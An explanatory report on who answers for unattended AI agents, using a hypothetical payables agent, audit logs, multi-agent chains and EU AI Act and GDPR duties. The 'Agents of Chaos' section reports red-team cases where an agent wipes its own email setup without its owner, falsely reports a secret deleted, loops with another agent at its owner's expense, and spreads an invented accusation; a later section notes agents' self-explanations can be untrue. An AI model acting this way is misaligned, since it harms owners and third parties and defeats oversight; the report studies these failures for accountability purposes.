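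Elsayed and Jones, who work for the AI governance company Credo AI, suggest having software fill in these cards automatically to keep them up to date. That could work well for permissions, which software can read from the agent's settings. But ownership is a management decision, and software could keep copying Nair's name from last year's card after she moved to another department.

### Power, time and a handover

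Nair needs the power to change the agent's rules, pause it and retire it. She can add a rule about repeated invoices herself, but she can't edit the instructions that Tallyworks keeps in its code, so she needs a contact there who will act on her requests. She should be able to pause the agent without asking anyone. Retiring it is harder, because Northmoor has a contract with Tallyworks and has moved its clerks to other work. If Nair can only recommend retiring it, the finance director should answer for any decision to keep the agent against her advice.

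She also needs time to review runs. Suppose an agent handles 40 invoices a day and she reads a fifth of its runs, taking six minutes to compare each one with the order and the delivery record. Those eight runs take 48 minutes a day, or four hours a week. If Northmoor made her the owner of five such agents, she would need four hours a day. A company can calculate this before it assigns an agent. If the owner does not have the hours, the runs may go unreviewed even though her name is on the card.

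When an owner leaves, the effect on the agent depends on whose access it uses. An agent that runs on Nair's login may stop when the IT department closes her account, and suppliers will go unpaid. An agent with its own credential will keep running, but its alerts will go to a mailbox nobody opens. The second problem could last much longer because payments would still go out on time.

A handover should therefore happen before the owner's last day. Nair would pass on the limits and her reasons for them, the agent's supplier notes, the open cases and any known faults. Her successor should then grant the standing authority again instead of inheriting it, because he would otherwise answer for a £10,000 limit he never considered. Some companies may prefer to record a job title, which stays valid when people move. But if the job is vacant for three months, the agent has no owner, so the record should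 also name a deputy.

### Sixteen workers and three roles for AI

People who are not the named owner of an AI system may also have to answer for it. Lee and colleagues interviewed six workers in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, all in the United States. Each had used a decision-support system at work for at least three months. The interviews took place at the participants' workplaces and lasted about an hour and a half, and the participants demonstrated the systems they used.

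The researchers compared who issued the important decisions, who could contest them, who had to explain them and who bore the consequences when something went wrong. They identified three roles for the AI system:

| Role of the AI system | Who decides | What the worker answers for | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (healthcare) | The worker | Their own decision | Warnings about when the output may be unreliable |
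| Arbiter (finance) | The AI system | A decision they did not make | Reasons to give the customer, and a way to record exceptions |
| Manager (management) | The AI system sets the expected course | Any departure from that course | A view of patterns over time, and people to discuss them with |

In finance, automated underwriting software approved or refused loans, and bankers explained the results to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused. He could only say, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had missed this context, but it gave them little opportunity to add it.

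Lee and colleagues call it accountability-authority asymmetry when a worker must answer for an outcome that an AI system decided. They call these workers "explainers-of-record". A banker in this position has to pass the explanation on to customers, so it must do more than help the banker understand the software. It must also tell customers what led to the refusal and what change might lead to approval.

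In the manager role, people had to justify rejecting the system's output but not accepting it. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Clerks at Northmoor could face the same pressure. A clerk who wrongly reopens an invoice that the agent closed has to explain a double payment, but if she accepts a wrong closure, people will probably ask Nair about it instead.

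### From loan officers to unattended agents

The study is small, and each role came mainly from one sector, so the researchers cannot tell whether the bankers' difficulties came from the software's role or from banking. They interviewed no executives, designers or customers. The systems were decision-support tools that workers dealt with directly, and the paper does not describe any of them as a trigger-driven agent.

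The last difference matters most for Northmoor. The bankers learned of a refusal while the customer was sitting there, but Nair learned of the closed invoice two months late. She does have more authority than the bankers had, because she set the payment limit and can switch the agent off, although she does not make the individual decisions.

The clerk who answers when Eskdale phones in August is the person at Northmoor most like the banker. He didn't configure the agent, cannot pause it and may never have seen its notes. He needs a record that he can explain to a supplier, the power to reopen the invoice, and someone to call about the overdraft interest. Lee and colleagues recommend asking, before deployment, where the AI system will fit in the chain of decisions, who will be held accountable for its output, and what the affected workers will need. Asking those questions at Northmoor would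 have identified the clerk as well as Nair.

A field study suggests the pattern extends beyond lending. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes employees who must defend AI decisions they did not make and often do not fully understand. The research lasted several years and covered banking, recruitment and biotechnology, according to SmarterArticles. Having to explain the AI's decisions tended to push employees into agreeing with it if they had no way to go on learning from their listeners.

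For Northmoor, this is a reason to let the clerks who review the agent's cases also talk to suppliers. When Eskdale tells a clerk that the second invoice was real, the clerk learns something about the agent's notes. If a separate call centre takes the complaint and only apologises, that information doesn't reach anyone who can correct the agent.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control. The operator then protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

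One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and the gauge operators relied on was misleading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite repeated trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

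Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose of the aircraft when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

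Elish also points out that, under American certification standards for aviation, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A company could create the same arrangement with an escalation rule. Suppose Northmoor's agent emailed Nair at 2:40 a.m. about a doubtful payment and sent the money at 6 a.m. unless she objected. The log would show that the agent gave notice and that Nair failed to respond.

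The closest parallel to an agent's owner is probably the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Her job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault, without ruling out charges against the driver. Investigators later reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in Volvo safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were off whenever Uber's software was driving.

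Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose, and technicians could not see the fault. By the time the public heard of the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident that operators seem to have had a chance to prevent.

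By that reasoning, Nair is fairly safe from blame, because the Eskdale mistake came to light slowly, made no headlines and was invisible to her when it happened. But unlike the Therac-25 technicians, she is listed in a company register as answerable for the system. A register of owners gives people someone to blame even when an agent runs unattended, with no operator.

How often this happens is unknown. Elish studied a few selected accidents and mostly American press coverage. She examined how people assign blame, which can differ from what a court decides. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

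### How responsibility thins out along a workflow

Blame can also fall on no one. SmarterArticles describes a framework from the journal *Digital Society* in which moral responsibility is gradually lost across the steps of an agent's workflow, called a "responsibility cascade". The framework is conceptual and includes no estimate of how common the problem is.

The Eskdale case shows how such a cascade could happen. Tallyworks designed the agent to save notes, expecting customers to read them. Nair relied on Tallyworks to make the notes safe. In February a clerk correctly cancelled the duplicate invoice, without knowing that the agent would turn this into a general rule. The IT team let the agent close invoices because its job required it. Each can give a reasonable account of their own step and point to someone else who might have caught the problem.

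The crumple zone and the cascade can occur in the same company. If everyone else's share of responsibility is hard to see, people looking for an explanation may settle on the only person named in the register.

### Is a name better than none?

A defender of named ownership can reply that an imperfect owner is better than none. Eskdale's clerk needs someone to phone, and a name in the inventory at least shows whom to wake when an alarm goes off at night.

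Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, also supports this reply. According to RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), greater proficiency with AI did not reliably reduce the bias, but making study participants accountable for their performance or the accuracy of their decisions did. A person who expects to explain a decision has a reason to examine it more carefully. But Nair was not reviewing a decision when the agent closed the invoice, so accountability can improve only what she does before and after, such as writing rules and reading notes, and only if she has time for either.

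Naming an owner can also do harm if the inquiry stops there. SmarterArticles argues that a court, regulator or newspaper will look first for a name on a form, and that a name is much easier to produce than an account of everyone who contributed. If Northmoor reprimanded Nair and closed the case, the agent's other notes would remain in use and the next supplier could suffer the same mistake.

None of this research compares companies that name owners with companies that do not. The reply seems right about finding and stopping faults, where even a poorly equipped owner is useful, but it is a much weaker justification for blaming her.

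### Knowledge and control at the same time

The legal scholars Fraser and Suzor (2025) offer a test for when accountability makes sense. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the responsible party must know about the risk and be able to control it at the same time. Matthias's older argument about learning machines also required both knowledge and control. The timing matters especially for a trigger-driven agent, because months can pass between the owner's decisions and the agent's actions.

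| Month | Event | Who knew what | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nair grants standing authority | Nair knew the payment limit; Tallyworks knew how the agent uses notes | Nair could add rules; Tallyworks could change the built-in instructions |
| February | The agent saves its note about Eskdale | The clerk knew that the duplicate was a one-off mistake | Nair could correct the note |
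| June | The agent closes the new invoice | Eskdale knew that the bill was new | Nair could reopen the invoice |
| August | Eskdale phones | Nair knows what happened | Nair can pay the bill, but the interest has already built up |

From February until the interest began to build up, Nair controlled the agent but lacked the relevant knowledge. The clerk and Eskdale each knew something useful but had no control over it. On a strict reading of the test, nobody could coherently answer for the loss.

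That reading would reward owners for not looking, and people already have reasons not to look. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), a blog post, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI system's predictions of default to decide on real loans of $10,000. Chan found that people avoid examining an AI system's reasons when that causes moral discomfort. An owner who suspects that her agent treats small suppliers badly might leave its notes unread for the same reason.

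The test works better if knowledge includes whatever the owner could have learned with the access and time she had. If Nair could open the supplier notes and had four hours a week for reviews, she should answer for never reading them. If Northmoor had given her five agents and no extra time, her finance director should answer for that. If Tallyworks had hidden the notes from customers, or never explained that a note could outweigh a new invoice number, Tallyworks would be the most accountable.

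Reed and colleagues point out that a model's developer knows its limitations but not how customers will use it, and that customers may not know those limitations. Suppliers may keep risks confidential or be unaware of them. Some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact, so an owner who asks all the right questions may still miss them.

Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI, but would also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. An organisation can reasonably answer for more than any of its employees. Northmoor had both the clerk's knowledge and Nair's control, and it could have arranged for them to talk. Whether Northmoor must also compensate Eskdale is a separate legal question.

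### One contact and several people who answer

The organisers of the MIT and BCG panel advise naming a human and also recommend, "Govern the system, not the agent." SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, since the first requires a single name and the second spreads responsibility among the developer, the deployer and whoever decided what the agent would do. They are compatible if the named person is the first contact and other people answer for the parts they control.

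A practical way to do this comes from *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), which proposes attaching responsibility to particular events in a workflow, such as starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change and putting it into service. People would then record who answers for each step as part of normal work, instead of trying to work it out after a failure. The proposal is for software development, but Northmoor could adapt it:

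| Part of the work | Who answers for it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limits, escalation rules and review of notes | Nair | Change the rules, correct notes, pause the agent |
| Built-in instructions and the way the agent uses notes | Tallyworks | Change the product and warn customers |
| The agent's credential | The head of IT | Narrow or cancel its access |
| The decision to use the agent, and Nair's hours | The finance director | Retire the agent, or pay for more review |
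| Replies to suppliers | The accounts clerk on duty | Reopen an invoice and refer the case to Nair |

With five entries, checks could be missed because each person assumed that another was doing them. Nair should therefore be required to bring the others in and be entitled to an answer from each of them. When Eskdale phones in August, the clerk would reopen the invoice and call Nair, who would find the February note. Tallyworks would then have to explain why its agent relied on that note over a new invoice number, and the finance director would have to say whether Nair had ever had time to read the note.

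## Tracing a failure through logs and chains of agents

Nair could find the February note because it was still in the agent's memory. To explain why the agent relied on it in June, she and Tallyworks need an audit trail, a record that lets someone reconstruct a run, its permissions and its effects. In the survey by Elsayed and Jones, 76% of executives rated such trails critical or highly critical.

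*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an investigator has to establish: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. A log can include every action and still leave the investigator unable to reconstruct what happened, for example if it shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer.

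### A record of one wrong payment

Suppose that in October Eskdale delivers 30 boards of an order for 40 but bills for all 40. Northmoor's rules send short deliveries to a clerk, Daniel Hart. He approves the invoice, and Northmoor pays £8,400 when it owes £6,300. The record might look like this:

| Field | What the record holds | Whom it rules in or out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and its source | Email from Eskdale's usual account, 6 October, 02:40 | Rules in Eskdale, which billed for boards it had not delivered; rules out a lookalike address, but not a break-in at Eskdale |
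| Agent identity | Payables agent, on its own credential | Rules out a payment made by hand on Nair's login |
| Model and instruction version | Same model as in September; Tallyworks instructions 3.2, new on 5 October | Rules in Tallyworks, which had just changed the instructions |
| Permissions in force | Matched invoices under £10,000; short deliveries need a clerk | Rules out Nair's limits, which required a check |
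| Inputs | Invoice: 40 boards; order: 40; delivery record: 30 | Rules out the warehouse, which counted correctly |
| Tool calls | Read all three documents, requested approval, scheduled the payment | Rules out a failure to retrieve the delivery record |
| Approval | Daniel Hart, 09:05; his screen read "Invoice matches order, £8,400" | Rules in Hart, but shows that nobody told him about the shortfall |
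| Effects | £8,400 left the account on 30 October; the ledger marks the order complete | Shows that Northmoor overpaid by £2,100 and may never chase the last ten boards |

September's approval requests included the number of boards delivered, but those written under version 3.2 did not. Tallyworks therefore has the most to explain, although Eskdale should refund the money. Without a copy of Hart's screen, the record would show only that he approved a bad invoice, and he would probably be blamed.

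One missing field can make a question unanswerable, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules that software can check, such as "this payment needs prior approval". If Northmoor did not record approvals, nobody could tell from the log whether the payment had followed the rule.

The log must record the permissions that applied when the agent acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an imaginary buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. If the log showed only the original limit, the purchase would look authorised.

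Even a full record does not prove that version 3.2 caused the overpayment, but Tallyworks could test this by rerunning the case under version 3.1 in a copy of the system that cannot send money. It would need more than one rerun because, as Reid and colleagues point out, runs with the same starting point can end differently. It would also need saved copies of the old instructions and the agent's notes as they stood on 6 October.

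### The agent's own account

Nair could also ask the agent why it left out the shortfall. Crane asked for an explanation after the PocketOS deletion and got a fluent one. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that records of an agent's reasoning are a "gold-mine" for debugging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log reasoning along with inputs and tool calls.

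A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence, because the model produces it in the same way as any other text, and it can be plausible without being true. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may give a coherent account that does not reflect how it reached its decision. According to Reid and colleagues, even the reasoning a model writes out before acting can differ from the strategy it follows. An explanation given weeks later is even weaker evidence, because the model has only the surviving records to work from.

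The explanation can still suggest where to look. *Reasoning Provenance* compares it to a doctor's case notes and proposes checking it against the agent's actions. For example, if an agent reported ruling out a network fault, the log should contain a network check. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's statements separate from what its tools returned, because the two can disagree. If Northmoor's agent claimed the delivery was complete, the delivery record of 30 boards would show that the claim was wrong.

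### What goes missing

Companies often delete logs after a fixed period. If Northmoor kept its logs for 90 days, Nair could still read the log of the June run in August, but the log of the February run that produced the note would be gone. Northmoor could avoid this by keeping the log of any run that creates a note for as long as the note is in use.

Privacy is a reason to keep less data, because invoice logs contain names, bank details and the times of each clerk's approvals. Nian and colleagues accept that full records can conflict with data protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, which require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction and encryption, but have not established which methods would leave a record good enough for an audit.

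Suppliers hold some of the other records needed to trace a failure. Tallyworks has the text of its built-in instructions, and the model's supplier may have the only record of a change to the model. A court might order them to hand over their records, but it cannot recover information they never logged.

Details also disappear when people copy an agent's output into an email or a support ticket. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote it. With all identity labels removed, the method identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, though other methods were right at most 4% of the time.

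Northmoor also has an interest in what its log shows, and anyone with the right access can edit an ordinary database without leaving a trace. A safer log adds a hash to each entry, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the one before it, so if anyone later changes an entry, the hashes no longer match. A digital signature lets outsiders check the log too. Nian and colleagues found such protection in only two of the earlier approaches they reviewed.

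### When one agent's output starts another

Now suppose Eskdale buys agents of its own. Northmoor's stock agent orders timber, Eskdale's sales agent accepts the order, and Eskdale's billing agent sends an invoice, which triggers Northmoor's payables agent. Even if every agent has a valid identity and credential, nobody may be able to trace the payment back to the person who authorised the purchase. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives several reasons: the events are in separate logs with different formats, agents in the middle may shorten or drop the original task and its limits, and all the logs must be kept until someone investigates.

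*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record of one agent's request to another. The record includes the identities of both agents, the permissions used, the outcome, an ID for the whole workflow and the ID of the task that led to the request. An investigator can use that last ID to work backwards from the payment to the invoice and then to the order.

A summary can break this link. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework, warns that once a workflow summarizes an agent's work as "the agent decided X", nobody can tell whether the agent chose X itself or carried out a decision delegated to it.

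The Singapore Consensus makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. Northmoor and Eskdale have no such layer between them and communicate only by email. Reid and colleagues propose that firms in this position share a way to verify agents' identities and a log that neither can secretly alter. Each firm would also sign the records of its own agents. A signature would stop Eskdale from later changing its account of what its agent did, though it would not prove that the action happened.

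### The problem of many hands

A complete trail may still leave no one clearly at fault. Suppose Northmoor needs 52 boards. Its stock agent adds a safety margin and orders 60. Eskdale's sales agent sells only in bundles of 40, so it offers 80, and the stock agent accepts because running out would be worse. The invoice for £16,800 matches the amended order, and Nair approves it. Northmoor now has 28 boards it does not need, worth £5,880, although each step followed a reasonable rule.

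This is the problem of many hands, in which many small contributions add up to a harm but none seems bad enough to justify blaming the person behind it. Chains of agents make it worse by adding decisions that no person made. The trail shows what each agent contributed, but not how to divide the blame. Northmoor would do better to decide beforehand who compares large orders with what the workshop needs, so that someone is responsible for the total.

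### Six agents in a laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make agents fail in a live laboratory. Six agents ran continuously on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, memory files, a shared chat service and few restrictions on the commands they could run. Each had an owner who controlled it, but other people and agents could also write to it. The agents could start work every 30 minutes or on a schedule, but these triggers often failed, and people started most of the actions.

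One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. A colleague asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages. After she confirmed the request, it wiped its own email setup. Nobody had consulted Chris, who had to reinstall the setup by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email on the provider's website.

In another case, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other. They did so for at least nine days, using at their owner's expense about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. Each reply triggered the next, so a reviewer reading one agent's log message by message might have noticed nothing wrong.

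In a third case, Ash mistook a researcher for Chris and followed her instruction to spread an accusation against a named person, which had been invented for the test. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list, and several recipients asked about the message within minutes. The accused, who had no dealings with the agent, would have suffered the main harm. A log that recorded only the identity Ash had accepted would have listed Chris as the person who gave the order.

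*Agents of Chaos* concludes that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". For the lost email setup, it considers whether responsibility lies with the colleague who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software or the company that supplied the model, but does not choose among them. It also argues that these agents lacked things accountability requires, including a reliable way to verify who was instructing them and on whose behalf they were acting.

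The study shows that such failures can happen, but does not estimate how often. The agents resisted several attempts to misuse them, and they ran on early software with much more access than Northmoor would need to give. Better records would not have settled who was responsible, though, because the researchers already had the chat logs and knew who had asked for what.

### The case for compulsory records

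Anita Srinivasan (LL.M. 2026) argues in a *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog post that lawmakers should require traceability in systems that combine several agents. She thinks current rules assume that a person authorised one AI system and that its developer is easy to identify. In a chain, an agent may select other companies' agents while it works, so no person chose the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

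If harm results from the way three companies' agents interact, the injured party has to show what each one contributed. Srinivasan argues that without a record of what passed between the agents, this is nearly impossible and a court would have no evidence for dividing the fault.

She proposes that regulators require a record at every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. A common identity standard would link each agent to its developer, because even a complete log helps little if nobody can tell whose agent it refers to. She also wants rules for dividing liability among developers.

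Some of the technology for tracing failures already exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' actions, and NIST, the US standards body, has made agent identity a research priority. Srinivasan thinks the missing part is a legal duty to use such tools. She says exchanges between agents usually go unlogged but gives no figures, and she does not discuss objections to her proposal.

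One objection is the cost of keeping these records. Making a record seems to take little computing time. Nian and colleagues report that their own tool, which checks each action and signs a record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. But the tool recorded only the agent that acted, not the full chain behind it, which is what Srinivasan most wants recorded. The test also left out storage, staff time and the work of agreeing a format with every trading partner. For a small supplier like Eskdale, those costs could exceed what an agent saves.

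Compulsory records could also enable surveillance. Northmoor could use them to rank its clerks by how fast they approve invoices, and a shared log could expose Eskdale's prices to its competitors. Hashes, which Nian and colleagues include among the ways to protect privacy, could partly solve this. Each firm could keep its own full records and give the other only a hash of each message. After a failure, they could use the hashes to check that nobody had changed the messages.

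A detailed log can also give a false impression of precision, because it encourages people to look for the one step that caused the failure. Experts often disagree about which step that was. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists, each with at least five years' experience, read the same 289 logs and marked every step they thought had led to a failure. All three agreed on only 16% of the marked steps, and 56% were marked by just one specialist. They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task.

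Software also has trouble tracing failures. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that automated methods are much better at identifying the agent at fault than the step where it went wrong.

The specialists were judging general research tasks, which an agent can often complete in several ways. A rule such as "pay only for boards that arrived" leaves less room for disagreement. Still, their results are a good reason not to make firms name a single faulty step after every failure. They are a much weaker reason not to record handoffs, because people who disagree about blame can still agree that Eskdale's agent sent an invoice for 40 boards.

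## What regulators require of organisations that run agents

Srinivasan's proposed duty to record handoffs would be new, but organisations that run agents already have other duties that apply before any harm occurs. Most of these depend on what the agent does, whose data it handles or which industry it works in, not on how a run starts.

| Rules | Whom they bind | What they require | Status in December 2026 |
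|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general duties | Developers and deployers | Avoid banned practices, make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, support staff training | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and deployers of AI for listed sensitive uses and in some regulated products | Provide human oversight, keep logs, monitor the system | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
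| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about people using their personal data | Make no solely automated decision with serious effects, with three exceptions | In force |
| UK rules on automated decisions | The same, in the UK | Give people safeguards, such as human review | In force |
| UK financial rules | Authorised firms and their senior managers | Achieve set outcomes and answer for failures | In force |
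| UK auditing standard | Auditors | Make one partner responsible for each audit's quality | In force |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Nobody | Recommends limits, accountable people, testing and user information | Voluntary |

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model already cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The Act applies to developers, which it calls "providers", that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

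Suppose Northmoor opens a workshop in Ireland and runs a recruitment agent there. When an application arrives, the agent scores the CV and emails the applicant an invitation or a rejection.

This agent would count as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, lists the sensitive areas, which include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Paying suppliers is not among them, so these duties would probably not apply to Northmoor's payables agent. They could apply if Northmoor used the agent to rate its clerks, because evaluating workers is a listed use.

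Adding an approval gate would not take the recruitment agent out of the high-risk category. According to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a listed use as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

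The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

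A provider that has already put a type of system on the market when the duties begin can keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly. This exemption may not last long for agents, whose developers often replace the model or rewrite the instructions, but it is unclear which of those changes would count as significant.

The duties already in force are lighter. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. If the payables agent emailed a clerk at an Irish supplier about a missing order number, the message should make clear that it came from an AI system. The July amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

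### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The amount of oversight must suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy.

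The duty to oversee an agent does not generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A recruitment agent could therefore comply without an approval step. But if it rejects an applicant at 11 p.m. and the manager first sees the decision in the morning, it is less clear how anyone is overseeing it "effectively". The manager could still reverse the decision then, unless the agent had already filled the job.

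Reed and colleagues list five duties that Article 26 places on deployers: follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, ensure the quality of input data, monitor the system and keep its logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. The overseers must also have training, authority and support, so putting a manager who cannot pause the recruitment agent in charge of oversight would not satisfy the article. Reed and colleagues regard most of these as duties of care, but treat the duty to suspend as absolute. Under a duty of care, the deployer has to make sure that monitoring exists, but does not promise that no harm will occur.

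Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That might not be long enough for a slow failure like Eskdale's, where the agent saved its note in February and nobody looked for the cause until August.

### Agents that choose their own tools

The Act divides duties between the provider, which builds a system for an intended purpose, and the company that uses it. This works for a program that only sorts CVs, because the provider knows what it will do. But an agent with many tools can, during a run, start doing something its provider did not foresee.

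Suppose the Irish workshop buys a general office agent and tells it to "keep the workshop staffed". The agent finds an online service that ranks job applicants and starts using it. The agent's provider did not design it for recruitment, nobody at the workshop chose the ranking service, and the service's supplier may not know that an agent is acting on its rankings.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them.

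If the provider clearly excluded recruitment, the workshop might itself become the provider. A deployer takes on a provider's duties when it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Data Protection Report gives the example of building an agent to sift CVs. The workshop would then have to document and test a system whose model and built-in instructions it cannot see. It is also unclear whether the workshop changes the purpose at all when the agent picks the tool. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on how companies in the supply chain share responsibility.

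Two other parts of the Act assume a stable system. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most suppliers of its tools, which is impossible for a tool that the agent discovers during a run. Providers must also assess a system before they sell it, but an agent with memory can behave differently after months of use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The paper advises providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

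A deployer can avoid much of the problem by letting the agent use only tools from an approved list. The workshop would lose some flexibility, but someone would have chosen each tool and could explain the choice.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to the recruitment agent. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that the article prohibits such decisions even if the person has not objected. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person obtain human review,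 give their view and contest the result.

The same model can be used in a decision made by a person or in one that is solely automated. If the workshop's manager pastes a CV into an assistant, reads the summary and decides to reject the applicant, a person has made the decision. If the application triggers a run and the agent sends the rejection before anyone reads it, the decision is solely automated, and losing the chance of a job is probably a significant effect. Checking a sample of rejections the following week would not change this, since the applicants have already had their answer.

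An approval gate helps only if the approver actually makes the decision. Helbing notes that a purely formal confirmation is not enough, so 60 rejections that a manager clicks through in five minutes probably still count as solely automated. An assistant can also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if its user always follows its recommendations. In the SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency, the EU's top court applied Article 22 to a score that played a determining role in another company's decision. Legiscope's *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making* cautions that the ruling does not cover every score.

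Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover most unattended runs. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* stresses that using an agent does not by itself bring a process under the article. The payables agent's decision about Eskdale falls outside it because Eskdale is a company and the GDPR protects people. If Eskdale were a sole trader, the owner could argue that two months without £8,400 affected them significantly.

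The GDPR's other duties apply to any agent that handles personal data, and they fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), makes clear that a controller keeps its duties when an agent does the work. It traces an agent's use of personal data back to the choice of the agent, its settings (including scheduled events) and its users' prompts. A company is therefore still responsible for what an agent does when no staff are present.

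According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

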